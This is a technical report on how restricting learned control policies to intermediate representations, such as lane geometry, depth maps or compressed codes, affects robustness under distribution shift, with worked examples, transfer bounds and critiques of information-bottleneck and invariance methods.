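# Intermediate representations and the robustness of learned control policies under distribution shift

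## Policies that act on an intermediate representation

A control policy is a rule that uses a machine's sensor data to choose an action, such as how far to turn a steering wheel or where to move a gripper. A learned policy is trained on data and is usually a neural network. Some learned policies take raw sensor data as input, while others receive only an intermediate representation, which is a reduced description of that data such as a depth map, the positions of a few tracked points or a short compressed code. Engineers restrict the input for several reasons, including faster learning, but this report is mainly about robustness. For example, a policy that never receives the colour of a wall may keep working when that colour changes.

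A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a policy is trained and those in which it is used. Small shifts have broken policies trained on pixels. *Robust Policies via Mid-Level Visual Representations* (2020) cites cases in which a water bottle in a robot's view, or morning light in place of midday sun, ruined performance. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots trained in simulation, still counts the mismatch between simulated and real environments among the most pressing challenges in the field.

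### From the road to the steering wheel

Consider a car that keeps its lane using one forward camera. The world is in some state s, which includes the car's place on the road, the weather and the paint on the barriers. The camera turns that state into an observation o, a single image. An encoder, which is a function that may be learned or written by hand, turns the image into the intermediate representation z. The policy turns z into an action a, here a steering command:

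s → o → z → a

The action moves the car, the camera takes a new image, and the process repeats. A small steering error therefore produces a slightly unfamiliar image, which can lead to a larger error.

*Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) uses lane keeping to show how little of an observation a policy may need. The camera supplies millions of bits, but a few bits about the car's orientation in the lane are enough. By rough arithmetic, a colour image of 280 by 210 pixels, at the usual 24 bits per pixel, holds about 1.4 million bits, while recording the car's sideways position and its angle to the road in 32 steps each takes ten bits.

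An actual controller can run on those two quantities. Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *DeepDriving*, drove a simulated car with the formula

steering = C × (angle − distance from lane centre / road width)

where C is a coefficient that varies with driving conditions. The colour of the sky does not appear in it. If an image taken at noon and an image taken at dusk yield the same angle and the same distance, the car steers identically in both, because the controller has nothing else to go on. That is how a restricted input can produce robustness. It also fixes the price: if two situations that call for different steering yield the same z, the policy must get at least one of them wrong.

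Engineers train such policies in two main ways. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy through trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Imitation learning fits the policy to the recorded actions of an expert, such as a human driver.

### Information, nuisance factors and shortcuts

Mutual information, written I(x; y), is the number of bits of information that one variable provides about another, or equivalently the drop in uncertainty about the second once the first is known. Suppose the camera showed only whether the car is left or right of centre and whether the sky is clear or overcast, with both options equally likely in each case and the two facts independent. The observation then contains two bits. The right action is to steer back towards the centre, so the car's side of the lane fully determines the action and provides one bit about it, and the sky provides none.

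The sky here is a nuisance factor, something that changes the observation but not the right action. A representation has invariance to the sky if it stays the same when the sky changes. It has sufficiency if it keeps everything needed to choose the best action. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, give these words exact definitions for prediction tasks. In the notation of the car, n is a nuisance if I(a; n) = 0, z is invariant to n if I(z; n) = 0, and z is sufficient if I(z; a) = I(o; a), where a stands for the right action. They then prove, for a sufficient representation, that

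I(z; n) ≤ I(z; o) − I(o; a)

A representation can carry at most as much information about a nuisance as it carries beyond what the task requires. If z copies both facts from the camera, this surplus is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is enough to encode the sky. If z carries only one bit and is still sufficient for the task, the surplus is zero, so z contains no information about the sky. Compression is appealing as a route to robustness largely because it doesn't require anyone to list the nuisances beforehand.

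The result depends on the nuisance being independent of the action, but some harmful features are not independent of it. One example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the correct action in the training data but does not determine it. Suppose trees shade the right edge of the training road, so the image is shaded 90% of the time when the car is right of centre and 10% of the time when it is left. Shade then provides about 0.53 bits of information about the correct action. A policy that steers left when the image is shaded and right otherwise will be correct 90% of the time in training. When the car drives back along the same road, the trees will be on its left, and the policy will be correct 10% of the time.

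ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990 after training on about five minutes of human driving. Pomerleau reports in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that one version learned on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other. Inspection of its internal units showed that it had only weak detectors for the road itself and steered mostly by the ditch.

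ALVINN already had a bottleneck, since its 960 inputs passed through five hidden units. Five continuous numbers can carry far more than five bits, so this was not compression in the sense of the inequality. Even a stricter limit might not have helped. Where the road edge is easy to see, the ditch is redundant and a minimal representation can drop it. On this road the edge was faint and the ditch held information that the edge did not, so a penalty on bits gives no reason to discard the ditch, which was the more useful cue. Pomerleau's remedy was more varied training.

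### Choosing the representation or compressing it

In one of the two families of restriction, the designer decides in advance what the policy can receive. The ditch would not have affected such a policy. Chen and colleagues trained a network to estimate 13 numbers from each image, including the heading angle, distances to lane markings and distances to cars ahead, and the controller acted on those numbers and the car's speed. Other designers pass on a depth map (the distance to the surface at each pixel), a segmentation (a label such as "road" or "vehicle" for each pixel) or keypoints (the image positions of a few chosen spots on an object). Intermediate representations also appeal to designers who train robots in simulation, because cameras are hard to simulate faithfully. Aljalbout and colleagues report that depth images and point clouds differ less between simulator and reality than colour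 images do, though real depth sensors have noise and gaps that simulators often leave out.

In the other family, the designer doesn't specify what z contains. Training determines this by maximising performance while limiting or penalising the amount of information z takes from the observation. Eysenbach and colleagues, for instance, maximise reward while allowing z an average of at most C bits per episode, where the designer chooses C.

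Designers also choose whether to train the encoder before the policy or jointly with it. A frozen encoder is trained first, on another objective, and stays unchanged while the policy learns. *Robust Policies via Mid-Level Visual Representations* used networks trained on traditional computer-vision objectives and gave their outputs, instead of pixels, to reinforcement learning as input. Eysenbach and colleagues trained the encoder and policy jointly. A frozen encoder cannot pick up shortcuts in the policy's training data, and it may have learned from far more varied images, but it cannot recover details that its earlier objective gave it no reason to keep. A jointly trained encoder can learn to keep details the policy needs, but it can also pick up those shortcuts.

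*Aligning Policy Encoders with a Shape Teacher* (2026) describes an encoder that keeps learning with the policy while an extra training objective pulls it towards the features of a pretrained model of three-dimensional shape. On two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks, pretrained policies with this objective reached the baseline's success rate 4.7 and 5.6 times faster. When something blocked part of the view, the aligned policy's performance fell about as much as the baseline's on one set of tasks and less on the other.

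### Kinds of shift

Such uneven results are to be expected, because "distribution shift" covers very different kinds of change. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies these changes by how they affect an ideal policy's inputs and outputs. A change is visual if it alters the images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would now act differently. A change can fall into more than one category. The table uses the same categories for the car, but splits visual changes into appearance and camera position.

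| What changes | Example for the car | Does the right steering change? | Could a restricted input help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Dusk, wet asphalt, a repainted barrier | No | Yes, if the encoder's output stays the same |
| Sensor or camera position | A new lens, a camera mounted lower | No | Only if the encoder copes with the new view |
| Layout | A sharper bend, a closed lane | Yes | Yes for the bend, no for the closure if z leaves out cones |
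| Physics | Black ice, a heavy load | Yes | Not by filtering the image |
| Instruction | "Take the next exit" | Usually | Only if z includes what the instruction refers to |

A shift in appearance is the natural case for an intermediate representation, because the pixels change but the correct action does not. Even then, the encoder has to work on the shifted image. If a controller uses only the distance to the lane marking, dusk affects it only through the network that estimates that distance, but a wrong estimate will steer the car wrongly, with no other input to correct it. Moving the camera poses the same problem, since it shifts every pixel from which the encoder infers the car's position in the lane, while the true position stays the same. Restricting the policy's input therefore moves the problem from the policy to the encoder, which helps only if the encoder is easier to make robust,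 perhaps because it can learn from more data.

Filtering an image cannot reveal a change in physics that the image does not show. Black ice, for example, may leave the image unchanged while altering what the driver should do. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore list the choice of representation as a remedy for gaps in perception, and address gaps in dynamics mainly by other means, such as measuring the robot's physical parameters. However, Eysenbach and colleagues found in 2021 that their compressed policies tolerated heavier bodies and lower friction better than an uncompressed one. Their method also rewards the policy for staying in predictable situations, so the benefit may come from more cautious behaviour rather than a cleaner input.

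Recent evidence suggests that no single representation is best under every kind of shift. *Ego Guidance* (2026) compares six encoders on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated robot-arm benchmark with seven kinds of shift. SigLIP2 had the highest average success rate, at 76.2%, and an encoder built for reconstructing images had the lowest, at 60.0%. DINOv2 did best under sensor noise and changed object layout, and Qwen-ViT did best under changed lighting and background texture. The policy learned to predict the encoders' features of future frames during training, but its input was not strictly limited to those features, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about bottlenecks.

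### The case for raw input

A representation that discards a nuisance factor removes one way for the policy to fail, but if it discards information the task needs, no policy acting on it can do the task. It can be hard to tell beforehand which information is needed, and this changes with the task. For example, paint colour is irrelevant to a robot told to pick up the cup but essential to one told to pick up the red cup. *Perspectives on Sim2Real Transfer for Robotics* (Höfer, Bekris and colleagues, 2020) records a debate whose participants disagreed on much but accepted that finding the right level of abstraction is key and difficult, because it requires knowing what is relevant to the task.

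End-to-end training, in which one network learns the whole path from raw observation to action, doesn't require designers to know in advance which information a representation should keep. Processing an observation o into a representation z also cannot add information about the right action, so under training conditions the best policy on z can at most equal the best policy on o. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that policies limited to a few bits of information often earn less reward on the tasks they trained on, which they think is probably unavoidable.

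In the best-known demonstration, again of lane keeping, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network at NVIDIA on less than a hundred hours of driving, using only the human's steering as the training signal (*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*). On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns between roads. It also handled roads without lane markings. The NVIDIA group argued that people choose intermediate goals such as lane detection because these are easy to interpret, which does not guarantee the best driving.

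In a follow-up, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) highlighted the image regions that most influenced the network's steering. Where no lines were painted, the network used parked cars or the grass at the roadside. It also responded to bushes lining the road, which the researchers thought an engineer would be unlikely to anticipate. To check that these regions affected the steering, they shifted only the highlighted pixels sideways. The steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the entire image, and much more than when they shifted only the background.

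*Feature Analysis and Selection for Training an End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Controller* (2017) describes another steering experiment, in which researchers covered parts of the image. Hiding the sky made little difference. Hiding the roadside preserved the general shape of the steering but made it less accurate. Cropping the image to the road surface would therefore have made the steering less precise, even though a sensible designer might consider the roadside a distraction.

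I don't think these results settle the matter, and neither would those who favor designed representations. Chen and colleagues trained an end-to-end network in a driving game as a baseline. It followed an empty track easily, but in traffic it drove erratically and often hit the cars ahead, while their 13-number system drove without collisions. The comparison was uneven, though, because the 13-number system learned from about 485,000 images and the end-to-end network in traffic from just over 80,000. The roadside bushes are ambiguous evidence too, because most of NVIDIA's road data came from central New Jersey, and a cue that marks the road edge there may not mark it elsewhere.

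The closest current relatives of these networks are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained models that map images and an instruction to robot actions. In real-robot tests, Gao and colleagues found that open-source VLAs often struggled when the instruction changed, even though their pretraining included internet-scale language data. Pretraining so much broader than a hundred hours of driving might have been expected to remove shortcuts specific to a narrow dataset.

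## What theory guarantees about transfer, and what it assumes

Experiments show how a policy performs under the shifts tested. A mathematical bound could give an upper limit on the loss under untested shifts, if its assumptions hold. The simplest such bound depends on how often the policy receives the same representation in training and in deployment.

### The total variation bound

Suppose an engineer trains a lane-keeping policy in a simulator and then installs it in a real car. In a given state s, the simulator produces the representation z with probability p(z), and the real camera and encoder produce it with probability q(z). The total variation distance between the two distributions is

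TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|

where the sum runs over all values of z. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no value in common.

Let g(z) be the expected reward, between 0 and 1, when the policy receives z in state s. Since the policy has no other input, g is the same function in the simulator and in the car. The gap in expected reward is therefore

Σ g(z) × (p(z) − q(z)) ≤ TV(p, q)

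The left side is largest when g is 1 wherever p exceeds q and 0 elsewhere. It then equals the total amount by which p exceeds q, which is the total variation distance.

For example, suppose every real image contains sensor noise that the simulator never produces. Then no raw image occurs in both settings, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows any loss. Now suppose an encoder turns each image into a segmentation, and we pair each simulated image with a real image of the same scene. If the two segmentations differ in 2% of pairs, the distance is at most 0.02, because the matching pairs contribute equally to both distributions. A policy that averages a reward of 0.90 per step in simulation would then average at least 0.88 on its first real step.

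The 2% here is a share of images. If noise mislabelled 2% of the pixels in every image, hardly any real segmentation would exactly match its simulated counterpart, and the distance could be close to 1 again.

No encoder can increase the total variation distance between two distributions. When it maps several observations to the same z, it adds their probabilities, which can cancel differences between the distributions but cannot create any. The bound for a policy on z is therefore at least as tight as the bound for a policy on raw images.

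It matters that p and q refer to the same state. If the real camera delivers mirrored images and the car is left of centre as often as right, the representation has the same distribution over a whole drive as in simulation. The overall distance is then 0, yet the policy steers the wrong way every time. With unlabelled images from both settings, engineers can compare only these overall distributions.

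### Many steps, and an attempt to measure the distance

A wrong action can take the car into a state that it would otherwise have avoided. Imagine that the simulated and the real car start in the same state, obey the same physics and have the same luck. If the one-step distance is at most δ in every state, the two cars act alike for t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^t. In the worst case a car that has deviated once earns nothing more, so the loss over T steps is at most

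Σ (1 − (1 − δ)^t) for t from 1 to T, which is at most δT(T + 1)/2

With δ = 0.02, this comes to about 1.04 out of a possible 10 over ten steps, but 57.5 out of 100 over a hundred. If the car recovers at once from each wrong action and loses only that step's reward, the loss over a hundred steps is at most 2, so how easily the car can recover from errors can matter more than the distance itself.

Ai, Wu and Hsu (2023), in *Invariance is Key to Generalization*, give the same T² growth for robots that learn by imitation, and they also tried to measure the distance. They use a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

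error in use ≤ error in training + distance + λ + sampling terms

The sampling terms shrink as the data grow. λ is the combined error of the best single rule for both settings. It is large for the mirrored camera because no steering rule suits both the normal and the mirrored image. Estimating λ requires examples of the right actions in the new setting, which engineers usually lack.

To measure the distance between simulated and real representations, Ai and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. They computed 2 × (1 − 2 × its error rate), which is 0 for a classifier at chance and 2 for a perfect one. Their walking robot learned in simulated homes and then navigated a laboratory, a corridor, a pavement and a grassland with no further training. The distances were 1.73 to 1.99 for colour images, 1.07 to 1.63 for depth maps, and 1.11 to 1.40 for maps of where the robot could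 walk.

Ai and colleagues conclude that the smaller distances explain why their policy, which received both maps, navigated better. Their measurements support this only loosely. An error rate cannot exceed 1, and the smallest distance they measured was 1.07, so the bound does not rule out total failure for any representation in any place. On the grassland, the two maps together had a distance of 1.82, slightly more than the 1.80 of colour images, yet the policy succeeded in 80% of trials with the maps and 20% with colour. Depth alone had a much smaller distance, 1.27, and succeeded in 60%. Adding the second map made the settings easier to tell apart, but it also gave the policy information it needed.

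### Wasserstein distance and smooth policies

Total variation counts a slightly brighter pixel and an entirely new scene as equally different, whereas Wasserstein distance depends on the size of the change. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Bounds that use it assume a Lipschitz policy, because small changes in the input are harmless only if the policy reacts smoothly to them. When the input changes by some amount, a Lipschitz policy's action changes by at most a constant K times that amount.

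Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Drone Acrobatics*, use this distance to justify training a drone in simulation on feature tracks, which record how distinctive points move across successive images. Let M and L be the distributions of observations in the real world and in simulation for a given state, and let J be the expected cost of a flight, so that lower is better. Their Lemma 1, which leaves aside differences in the motors, is

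J(real) − J(simulated) ≤ B × K × average of W(M, L)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the average is over the states that the drone visits in reality, and B is a constant that depends on how smoothly the policy acts. The proof has two steps. An earlier lemma by other researchers limits the difference in cost between two policies by the distance between their actions, and the Lipschitz property limits that distance by K times the distance between the observations.

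Lemma 2 concerns an encoder f that satisfies the condition

W(f(M), f(L)) ≤ W(M, L)

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a policy acting on the output of f has a smaller gap between simulation and reality than a policy acting on raw observations.

Kaufmann and colleagues assume that the condition holds. They argue that feature tracks depend mainly on a scene's geometry and little on how its surfaces look, which is plausible, but they did not measure the two distances. Every encoder satisfies the corresponding condition for total variation, as shown above, but an encoder can easily violate it for Wasserstein distance. For example, if a pixel has brightness 0.49 in simulation and 0.51 in reality, an encoder that outputs 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it increases the distance from 0.02 to 1. Segmentation networks have thresholds of this kind wherever their output switches from one class to another.

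Wasserstein distance also depends on units, which is why Ai and colleagues decided against using it for their measurements. Dividing all pixel values by 255 makes the distance 255 times smaller without bringing simulation any closer to reality. Lemma 1 still holds after this rescaling, because a policy that takes the same actions on the smaller values needs a K that is 255 times larger. But the proof of Lemma 2 compares only the distances, so it implicitly assumes that both policies have the same K and the same B, although they are different networks with different inputs.

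Even if the constants were equal, the conclusion would not follow, because the lemma compares only upper bounds on the gaps. A policy with a bound of 0.3 can have a gap of 0.05, which is smaller than the 0.08 gap of a policy with a bound of 0.1. A small gap also does not guarantee good performance. A drone that sends its motors the same command whatever it observes has K = 0 and no gap between simulation and reality, but it crashes in both. The designer has to establish separately that the representation is sufficient for the task.

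The experiments in the same paper are better evidence than the lemmas. When Kaufmann and colleagues changed the background images in simulation, a controller using camera images fell from 80% success to 0%, while the one using feature tracks stayed at 100% and later flew a real drone.

### What a limit on bits guarantees

All the bounds above involve a distance to the new setting, which engineers may be unable to measure in advance. A guarantee that depended only on how many bits the policy uses would avoid this problem. Eysenbach and colleagues offer one in *Robust Predictable Control* (2021). They treat an environment with random events as a mixture of environments without any, each described by a string of b random bits that settles every chance event beforehand. Let R be the policy's expected reward over the whole mixture, R̂ its reward in one environment drawn from it, and C the policy's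 limit in bits per episode. Their Lemma 5.3 is

P(|R̂ − R| > ε) ≤ (C + 1) / (2bε² − 1)

With C = 10, b = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the right side is 11/199, or about 5.5%. With C = 100 it is about 51%, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the policy uses more information.

The lemma covers generalisation to new draws from the same mixture, not distribution shift. If the mixture consists of dry roads in summer, the lemma bounds how far the reward on one such road can differ from the average, but it doesn't apply to snowy roads.

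The proof also raises a difficulty. Eysenbach and colleagues describe it as a direct application of a theorem about classification from *Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017). The original theorem has the same formula, but with d in place of C and m in place of b. d is the number of bits that the learned rule reveals about its training sample, and m is the number of independent training examples. The theorem bounds the probability that the training error rate differs from the true error rate by more than ε.

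A policy's bitrate measures the information it takes from its observations, which differs from the information its weights contain about the training data. A policy could memorise a successful sequence of actions from training and replay it without using its observations. Its bitrate would then be zero, although its weights would reveal a great deal about the training data.

A small example shows that the lemma needs another condition. Suppose the first random bit decides whether going left or going right earns a reward of 1, the other choice earns 0, and the remaining 9,999 bits are irrelevant. A policy that always goes left uses no information, so C = 0. Its average reward is 0.5, but it earns 0 or 1 in each environment, so it is always off by 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives such a deviation a probability of at most 0.5%. Requiring the reward to be an average over many independent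 chance events would exclude this case. The error rate of Bassily and colleagues is such an average, taken over independent examples.

Lemma 5.2 in the same paper does cover one change of conditions, the loss of all sensor data. The policy then predicts each new representation from the previous one and its last action. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that it loses at most R_max × √(C/2), where R_max is the largest possible total reward. The proof again uses the total variation bound, this time for whole episodes. However, the guarantee is meaningful only when C is very small, and at 10 bits it allows the loss of all reward. By their own calculation, with a common setting for how much later rewards count, a meaningful guarantee requires the policy to use no more than about 0.02 units of information per step on average. In their tests with missing observations, they set the limit at 0.1 bits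 for one simulated robot and 3 bits for another.

Two years earlier, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) had stated the main caveat in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*. They favoured compressed features because these have a tighter worst-case bound on generalisation, but conceded that more compression does not guarantee robustness when the distribution shifts. They still considered robustness a reasonable assumption in most environments, where a consistent mechanism such as the laws of physics underlies every situation the policy encounters.

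### A shortcut that survives compression

A consistent mechanism does not guarantee transfer if a shortcut is more informative than the cause. Consider a robot that chooses between two equally common actions after observing two one-bit features. The causal feature, say the shape of an object, matches the right action 90% of the time and provides 0.53 bits of information about it. The colour of the background matches the right action 95% of the time in training and provides 0.71 bits.

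The information bottleneck is a training objective that rewards useful information in the representation and charges a price β for every bit taken from the observation:

maximise I(z; a) − β × I(z; o)

A representation that copies the shape scores 0.53 − β, and one that copies the colour scores 0.71 − β, so colour scores 0.18 higher whatever the value of β. The robot succeeds 95% of the time in training, but only 50% of the time once background colours are random. A policy restricted to shape would still succeed 90% of the time.

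The encoder could also keep both features. If their errors are independent, the two together provide 0.83 bits of useful information, but shape adds only 0.12 of those bits and uses 0.58 more bits, so keeping it improves the objective only when β is below about 0.2. Even then, shape would not help the policy. When the features disagree, colour is right 68% of the time in training, so the best policy given both always follows colour, as it would without shape. Compression therefore neither causes nor prevents the failure in this example.

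Achille and Soatto's inequality gives no protection here, because this colour is not independent of the right action in the training data. More data from the same source would not help either, because colour would still be the better predictor.

### Requiring invariance across environments

Data from several sources can reveal which features have a stable relation to the right action. Suppose the robot trains in two buildings. Colour matches the right action 98% of the time in one and 92% in the other, which still averages 95%, while shape matches it 90% of the time in both. Only shape has a stable relation to the action. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for a representation on which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment.

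This works only if the predictor outputs probabilities. A rule that outputs only an action could make the best possible use of colour in both buildings by following it, but a predictor of probabilities would need to output 98% in one building and 92% in the other.

*Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) combines this requirement with compression through a term I(a; e | z), the information the environment e provides about the right answer once z is known. For shape the term is zero. For colour it is only about 0.015 bits, because 98% and 92% are close. Colour has an advantage of 0.18 bits in the rest of the objective, so shape scores higher only if the designer weights the invariance term more than twelve times as heavily as useful information. If colour matched the action equally often in both buildings, no weight would be large enough.

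Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, examine when a learner needs invariance and when it needs compression. In one example, compression alone favours the shortcut. The right answer depends, apart from some noise, on whether two causal bits differ, but a single spurious bit predicts the answer better in training. Passing on both causal bits takes two bits and passing on the spurious one takes only one, so the bottleneck excludes the causal bits. An encoder able to compute whether the causal bits differ could pass on the result in one bit, but the spurious bit would still predict the answer better in training.

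Invariance alone can also fail, even when the causal feature completely determines the answer. Let x be 1 if the car is right of centre and 0 if it is left, and let y be a measure of shade that is also 0 or 1 in training and matches x 90% of the time. A rule that steers left whenever x + 0.8y exceeds 0.9 makes no mistakes in any training environment, so it passes the invariance test however many environments there are. On a road with much darker shade, y might be 3 while the car is left of centre. The sum is then 2.4, so the car steers further left. A bottleneck prevents this by removing the shade, because x alone is just as accurate in training and takes one bit, while both features together take about 1.47 bits.

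Ahuja and colleagues prove a theorem about such cases for linear models. They distinguish tasks in which the causal features contain all the input's information about the answer from tasks in which a spurious feature adds information. The robot with the coloured background has a task of the second kind.

| Do the causal features hold all the available information? | Ordinary training | Bottleneck only | Invariance only | Both |
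|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (classification) | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| No (regression) | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Designers seldom know which kind of task they have, so Ahuja and colleagues recommend using both the invariance principle and the information bottleneck. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck* covers single predictions, however, not policies whose actions determine what they observe next. A guarantee for control would still have to account for errors that accumulate over many steps.

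Their tests only partly support the theorem. On an artificial problem with fully informative causal features and three training environments, ordinary training had an error rate of 42% and invariance alone 45%, while the bottleneck had 0%, with or without invariance. On another problem, where the causal features were only partly informative, all four methods had error rates of 48% or 49%. That problem was solvable, since a model trained on data with the spurious features scrambled had an error rate of 1%. The results may differ from the theorem partly because the working algorithm only approximates it, penalizing the variance of the output instead of its entropy and penalizing gradients instead of requiring invariance.

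Later work has kept the combination of invariance and an information bottleneck. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) summarises it as choosing, among all highly predictive invariant predictors, the one with the least entropy. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) compares versions of IRM by how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy, and reports results that favour adding the bottleneck.

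The theorem's conditions are hard for a robot with a camera to meet. In classification, the causal features must stay within the range they covered in training. Ahuja and colleagues prove that without this condition, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success when the training examples of the two classes are clearly separated, because several dividing lines then fit the data equally well and new cases may fall between them. For the car, the condition rules out bends sharper than any in the training data.

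In regression, the theorem requires more than twice as many training environments as input values. A colour image of 280 by 210 pixels has 176,400 values, so a policy that receives one would need more than 352,800 environments. A policy that receives only the 13 numbers of *DeepDriving* would meet this condition with 27 environments.

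## Information the policy loses

A policy that receives only the 13 numbers used in *DeepDriving* cannot respond to anything those numbers leave out, such as the colour of a traffic light. Whether an omission matters depends on the task. In control, an action affects both immediate and later rewards, so what a task requires can be defined in two ways.

### Keeping the best action or keeping its value

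Suppose for now that each observation reveals the whole state s, and write φ(s) for the representation that the encoder produces. Let π*(s) be the best action in s. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward to expect from taking action a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, call a representation

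π*-sufficient if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies π*(s₁) = π*(s₂)

Q*-sufficient if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a

A Q*-sufficient representation is also π*-sufficient, because the best action is the one with the highest Q*. The converse is false. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives a counterexample, simplified here. A delivery robot stands at a junction. Turning left earns nothing and leads to a full loading bay, where pressing a button and waiting both earn 3. Turning right earns 1 and leads to an empty bay, where pressing earns 1 and waiting earns 0. Turning left and then pressing earns the highest possible total, 3.

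Suppose the encoder gives both bays the same representation. This representation is still π*-sufficient, because pressing is a best action in either bay, but it is not Q*-sufficient, because pressing is worth 3 in one bay and 1 in the other. A robot trained with Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning that estimates Q* from experience, will learn a single value v for pressing in both bays, so turning left appears to be worth v and turning right 1 + v. The robot turns right and earns 2.

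Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate the general result that Q-learning finds the best policy if the representation preserves Q*, but can settle on a worse one if it preserves only the best action. They add that policy search may still work. A method that scores whole episodes would score turning left and pressing at 3. Imitation learning would also succeed here if the expert always turned left and pressed. A representation that works for imitation can therefore fail when engineers reuse it for reinforcement learning.

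### Three objectives for training an encoder

Engineers often train an encoder before they know the reward, by maximising some mutual information in recorded data. Rakelly and colleagues examine three such objectives:

forward: I(z at t+1; z at t, a at t)

state-only: I(z at t+k; z at t)

inverse: I(a at t; z at t+k | z at t)

The forward objective rewards representations that predict the next representation when combined with the action. The state-only objective rewards predicting the next representation without the action. The inverse objective rewards representations that make it possible to infer which action led from one to a later one.

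Only the forward objective guarantees a Q*-sufficient representation, and it does so for every reward that depends on the state alone. The proof assumes that the data cover all states and actions and that training reaches the objective's maximum. At that maximum, z predicts the next state, given the action, as well as the true state does. Later rewards depend on later states, so z also predicts total future reward equally well. Two states with the same z therefore have the same Q* for every action. The guarantee can fail if the reward depends directly on the action. For example, suppose a lamp flashes red or green at random and the robot earns a reward for pressing the matching button. The color doesn't help predict the next state, so the encoder may drop it.

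A slightly changed version of Rakelly and colleagues' counterexample shows what goes wrong without the action. A robot moves at random among junction A, junction B, a charger and an empty room. At junction A, left leads to the charger and right to the empty room. At B, the directions are reversed. From the charger or the empty room, the robot returns to a random junction.

| Representation | State-only objective | Forward objective |
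|---|---|---|
| All four places distinct | 2 − 1 = 1 bit | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits |
| Junctions A and B merged | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit |

Each entry is the amount by which knowing the current place (and the action, for the forward objective) reduces uncertainty about the next place. Merging the junctions does not change the state-only objective, because the charger and the empty room are equally likely after either junction. But a robot that cannot tell the junctions apart reaches the charger only half as often as it could. The merged representation also earned half the best return in the original example.

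An encoder trained with the inverse objective can drop anything the robot does not control. A car's movement shows whether it accelerated or braked, so the encoder can identify the action without recording the colour of the traffic light. Requiring z to also predict the current reward does not solve the problem, since a waiting car may earn the same reward at red as at green. In Rakelly and colleagues' counterexample for this objective, the policy again earned half the best return.

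They then tested the objectives on a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and gave its output to a reinforcement learner. With the inverse objective, the policy learned more slowly and ended with a lower return, and a decoder could not accurately recover the fruit's position from the representation. In a second version, the paddle was a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action could fully open or close the gripper, so its current state did not help predict its next one. Predictions from the state-only representation of whether the gripper was open were about as accurate as chance, and the policy did poorly. In both games, the forward objective worked at least as well as training the encoder through reward alone.

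An encoder can maximise the inverse objective whether it drops the fruit or copies the whole image. Rakelly and colleagues therefore added an information bottleneck to the inverse encoder and tightened it as far as they could without making the actions harder to predict. The failure came from combining this compression with an objective that can be maximised without information about the fruit. The state-only encoder lost the gripper even without an added bottleneck.

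The forward objective retains everything that is predictable, including nuisance factors, which is a drawback for robustness. It still worked when the background contained random coloured circles or circles that bounced around the screen. But Rakelly and colleagues warn that a small network might use its capacity to represent a more complex moving background rather than the fruit.

### When memory can restore what is missing

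The definitions so far concern a policy that acts only on the current representation. A task is fully observed if the current observation contains everything needed to predict the outcome of each action. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that dropping bits can turn a fully observed task into a partially observed one. What happens next may then depend on earlier events as well as on the current z. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual remedy as a belief, a probability distribution over the true states given the whole history. It also derives conditions under which an encoder makes a belief unnecessary.

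Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, and an encoder reports its distance from the lane centre but not its angle to the road. If the distance is 0.50 m at one moment and 0.60 m a tenth of a second later, the car has moved 0.1 m sideways while travelling 1 m, so its angle is about 6 degrees. A policy that stores one earlier distance can therefore recover the angle. But if the encoder rounds distances to the nearest 0.1 m, the true sideways movement could be anything from 0 to 0.2 m, and the angle anything from 0 to about 11 degrees. A longer record would narrow the range, but the car keeps drifting while the policy collects it.

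A policy can use memory to recover a variable missing from its representation only if the inputs it still receives carry information about that variable before the policy must act. A record of lane positions will not reveal the colour of a traffic light, but the movement of the cars ahead might, if the representation includes them.

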